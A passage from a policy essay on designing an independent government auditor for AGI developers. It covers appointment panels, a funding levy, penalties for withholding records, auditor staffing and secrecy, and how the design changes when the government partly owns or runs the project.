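Suppose one party controls the White House and both chambers, as in 2026, and wants a loyal official to run the office. Its four panel members need a fifth vote from the other party. If the four boycott the panel, the Clerk draws a name from the reserve list after 120 days. A party gains from a boycott only if it prefers that list to anyone the panel might now agree on, and even then the office goes to someone whom members of both parties accepted.

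The rule would be weakest at the start, because the first panel would have no reserve list. The law would have to provide an interim head, or opponents could keep the office from opening by staying away. A cross-party panel also doesn't help if both parties want an auditor friendly to the industry.

#### A budget cut

A House committee's vote to halve the office's money would have no effect by itself, because the levy wouldn't need an annual vote. But Congress could still change the formula by law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also has standing funding, drawn from the Federal Reserve, and in 2025 Congress cut the ceiling on it by nearly half in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

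The levy would therefore protect the auditor from a hostile committee or a deadlock between the chambers, but not from a president and both chambers acting together. The formula should also raise the levy in line with pay in the industry. Even at 3 per cent annual inflation, a fixed budget would lose about 19 per cent of its value over a seven-year term.

#### A refusal of records

Suppose next a developer refuses to show the auditors its security tests for an unreleased model, claiming they are trade secrets. After ten days, the office publishes a notice of the refusal. Customers and insurers can act on the notice immediately, while a state attorney general asks a judge to order access. The judge hears the developer's case for secrecy and decides whether the auditors can see the tests.

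The penalty has to fit companies of very different sizes. The House draft's maximum fine for breaking its transparency rules is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is 73 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but only 0.7 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The larger company might choose to pay the fine to keep a damaging file closed. A fine set as a share of revenue would be harder to treat as a business expense.

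Fining a developer for withholding a file doesn't help if the auditors don't know that the file exists. Brundage and his colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers and tracking how a developer uses its computing power, so that it cannot easily hide a training run. They acknowledge that their highest assurance level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception, is not yet feasible.

#### An ignored report

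The design would work worst if the auditors did their job and nobody acted on their findings. Suppose they find that thieves could steal a model's weights, and the developer releases the model anyway. The office cannot stop the release. The developer writes a reply and the panel holds a hearing, but the majority may not want to go further.

Governments could refuse to buy from developers without a satisfactory audit, as Brundage and his colleagues recommend, especially for health and defence. But some developers don't sell to the government, and the president largely controls federal purchasing. Congress could instead let a regulator halt a release, but the president could probably dismiss the regulator's head. Putting inspection and enforcement in separate offices would at least prevent a president who blocked enforcement from also suppressing the finding.

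### Could the developer become too powerful?

An AGI developer could grow rich enough to fund many election campaigns, and its systems might help it lobby better than anyone can today. The legislators who are supposed to defend the auditor might then take the developer's side.

This is a good reason to put the protections into law early. Once the rules exist, a developer has to persuade Congress to change them, which is harder than persuading it to do nothing. Even if the panel loses interest, the levy still brings in money and the reserve list still fills a vacancy. State attorneys general from both parties are also harder to win over than one federal agency.

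But a developer with enough influence to get the law repealed could remove all these protections at once. If AGI gives a company that much power, an audit afterwards will be too late, so the auditors would need to see models during development, before release. For the same reason, the office would have to exist before most legislators felt any urgent need for it.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and speed

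Developers have legitimate secrets, and every auditor who learns them could leak them. Brundage and his colleagues suggest strict background checks, reading the most sensitive material only on site, and dividing it among several auditors. If no single auditor sees everything, an important connection might go unnoticed, so at least the lead auditor should see the whole file. Brundage and his colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration or a standards body. In the American design, a judge could settle them. In either case, the audited company would no longer decide what the public may read.

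Staff would also be hard to find. Brundage and his colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised AI evaluation organisations employed only a few hundred people full time, including 21 to 50 at METR. A new office could easily take most of the good people from these organisations.

The office could instead hire those groups, as long as it chose and paid them. University researchers could do some of the technical work, and people who had recently left a developer could advise on narrow questions but not lead an audit. The office would also have to pay much more than ordinary civil service rates. The accounting board shows that Congress can allow this, and that such salaries can become a target later.

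A standing office would avoid a new search for an auditor before each job, but it would have to work differently from GAO to keep up with models that change every few weeks. Brundage and his colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. A conclusion about a model's safeguards might lapse as soon as the developer retrained the model, while one about how the company handles staff complaints could last a year. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new checks, and software could monitor smaller changes in between.

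Under this rule, readers would have to check whether a finding was still current, and developers might make small changes just to void a bad one. Only good findings should therefore expire automatically. A developer that had fixed a flaw could ask the auditors to come back and confirm the fix.

### A bad head for seven years

The panel might choose somebody lazy or too fond of the industry, and six votes are hard to get. Single terms make this worse, because the head cannot earn reappointment by working hard.

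A shorter term would limit the damage, but the head would start thinking about the next job sooner. A better safeguard would be for the office to have a separate team, with the same access, retest a random fifth of its findings each year, much as engineers rechecked smoke readings in Gujarat. The panel would publish both sets of results. Britain's AI Security Institute or another ally's experts could sometimes do the retesting, if the developer's security rules allowed it. If the head's work kept failing these checks, the panel could dismiss the head for neglect of duty, which is a clearer ground than disagreement with the findings.

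### When the government is a partner or the owner

The design assumes that the government and the developer have different interests, which may not be true if the developer supplies the armed forces or the government owns part of it. The executive would then have its own reason to want a favourable report. The US government, for example, has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025. A regulator in the Commerce Department would be badly placed to audit such a company, because the president could dismiss the regulator's leaders. A legislative office would have less of a conflict of interest, and state attorneys general would have even less. The rest of the design could stay the same.

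If the state runs the AGI project itself, the audited body is part of the executive, which GAO and the NAO were built to audit. Congress also has strong leverage that it lacks over a private firm, because the project needs public money.

Several parts of the design would have to change. A levy makes no sense when the government would be paying itself, so the law could reserve a fixed share of the project's budget for its auditors. Half a per cent of a $20 billion project would provide $100 million. Congress could not expect state attorneys general to force a secret federal laboratory to grant access, so it could instead fund the project in six-month instalments and hear from the auditor before voting on each one. The auditor would report only whether the project had granted access, and Congress would decide whether to release the money, which avoids the problem in *Bowsher*.

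Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than at a private company. The president can already stop GAO from suing for records by designating an activity as intelligence work, so the law would have to exempt this auditor from such designations. The panel would need members with access to the most sensitive programmes, such as the leaders of the intelligence committees. They would receive the full report, while the public might learn only that an audit had taken place.

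In that situation the public would have to trust eight legislators, who could not explain their decisions and might be as eager as the president to build AGI before a rival country did. Foreign governments would have the strongest reason to demand an independent check on the project, but they would be the least likely to get access to it. Splitting the panel evenly between the parties would still give the opposition a share of the information and a vote on the auditor, but if both parties supported the project, the split would not put an opponent of it on the panel.
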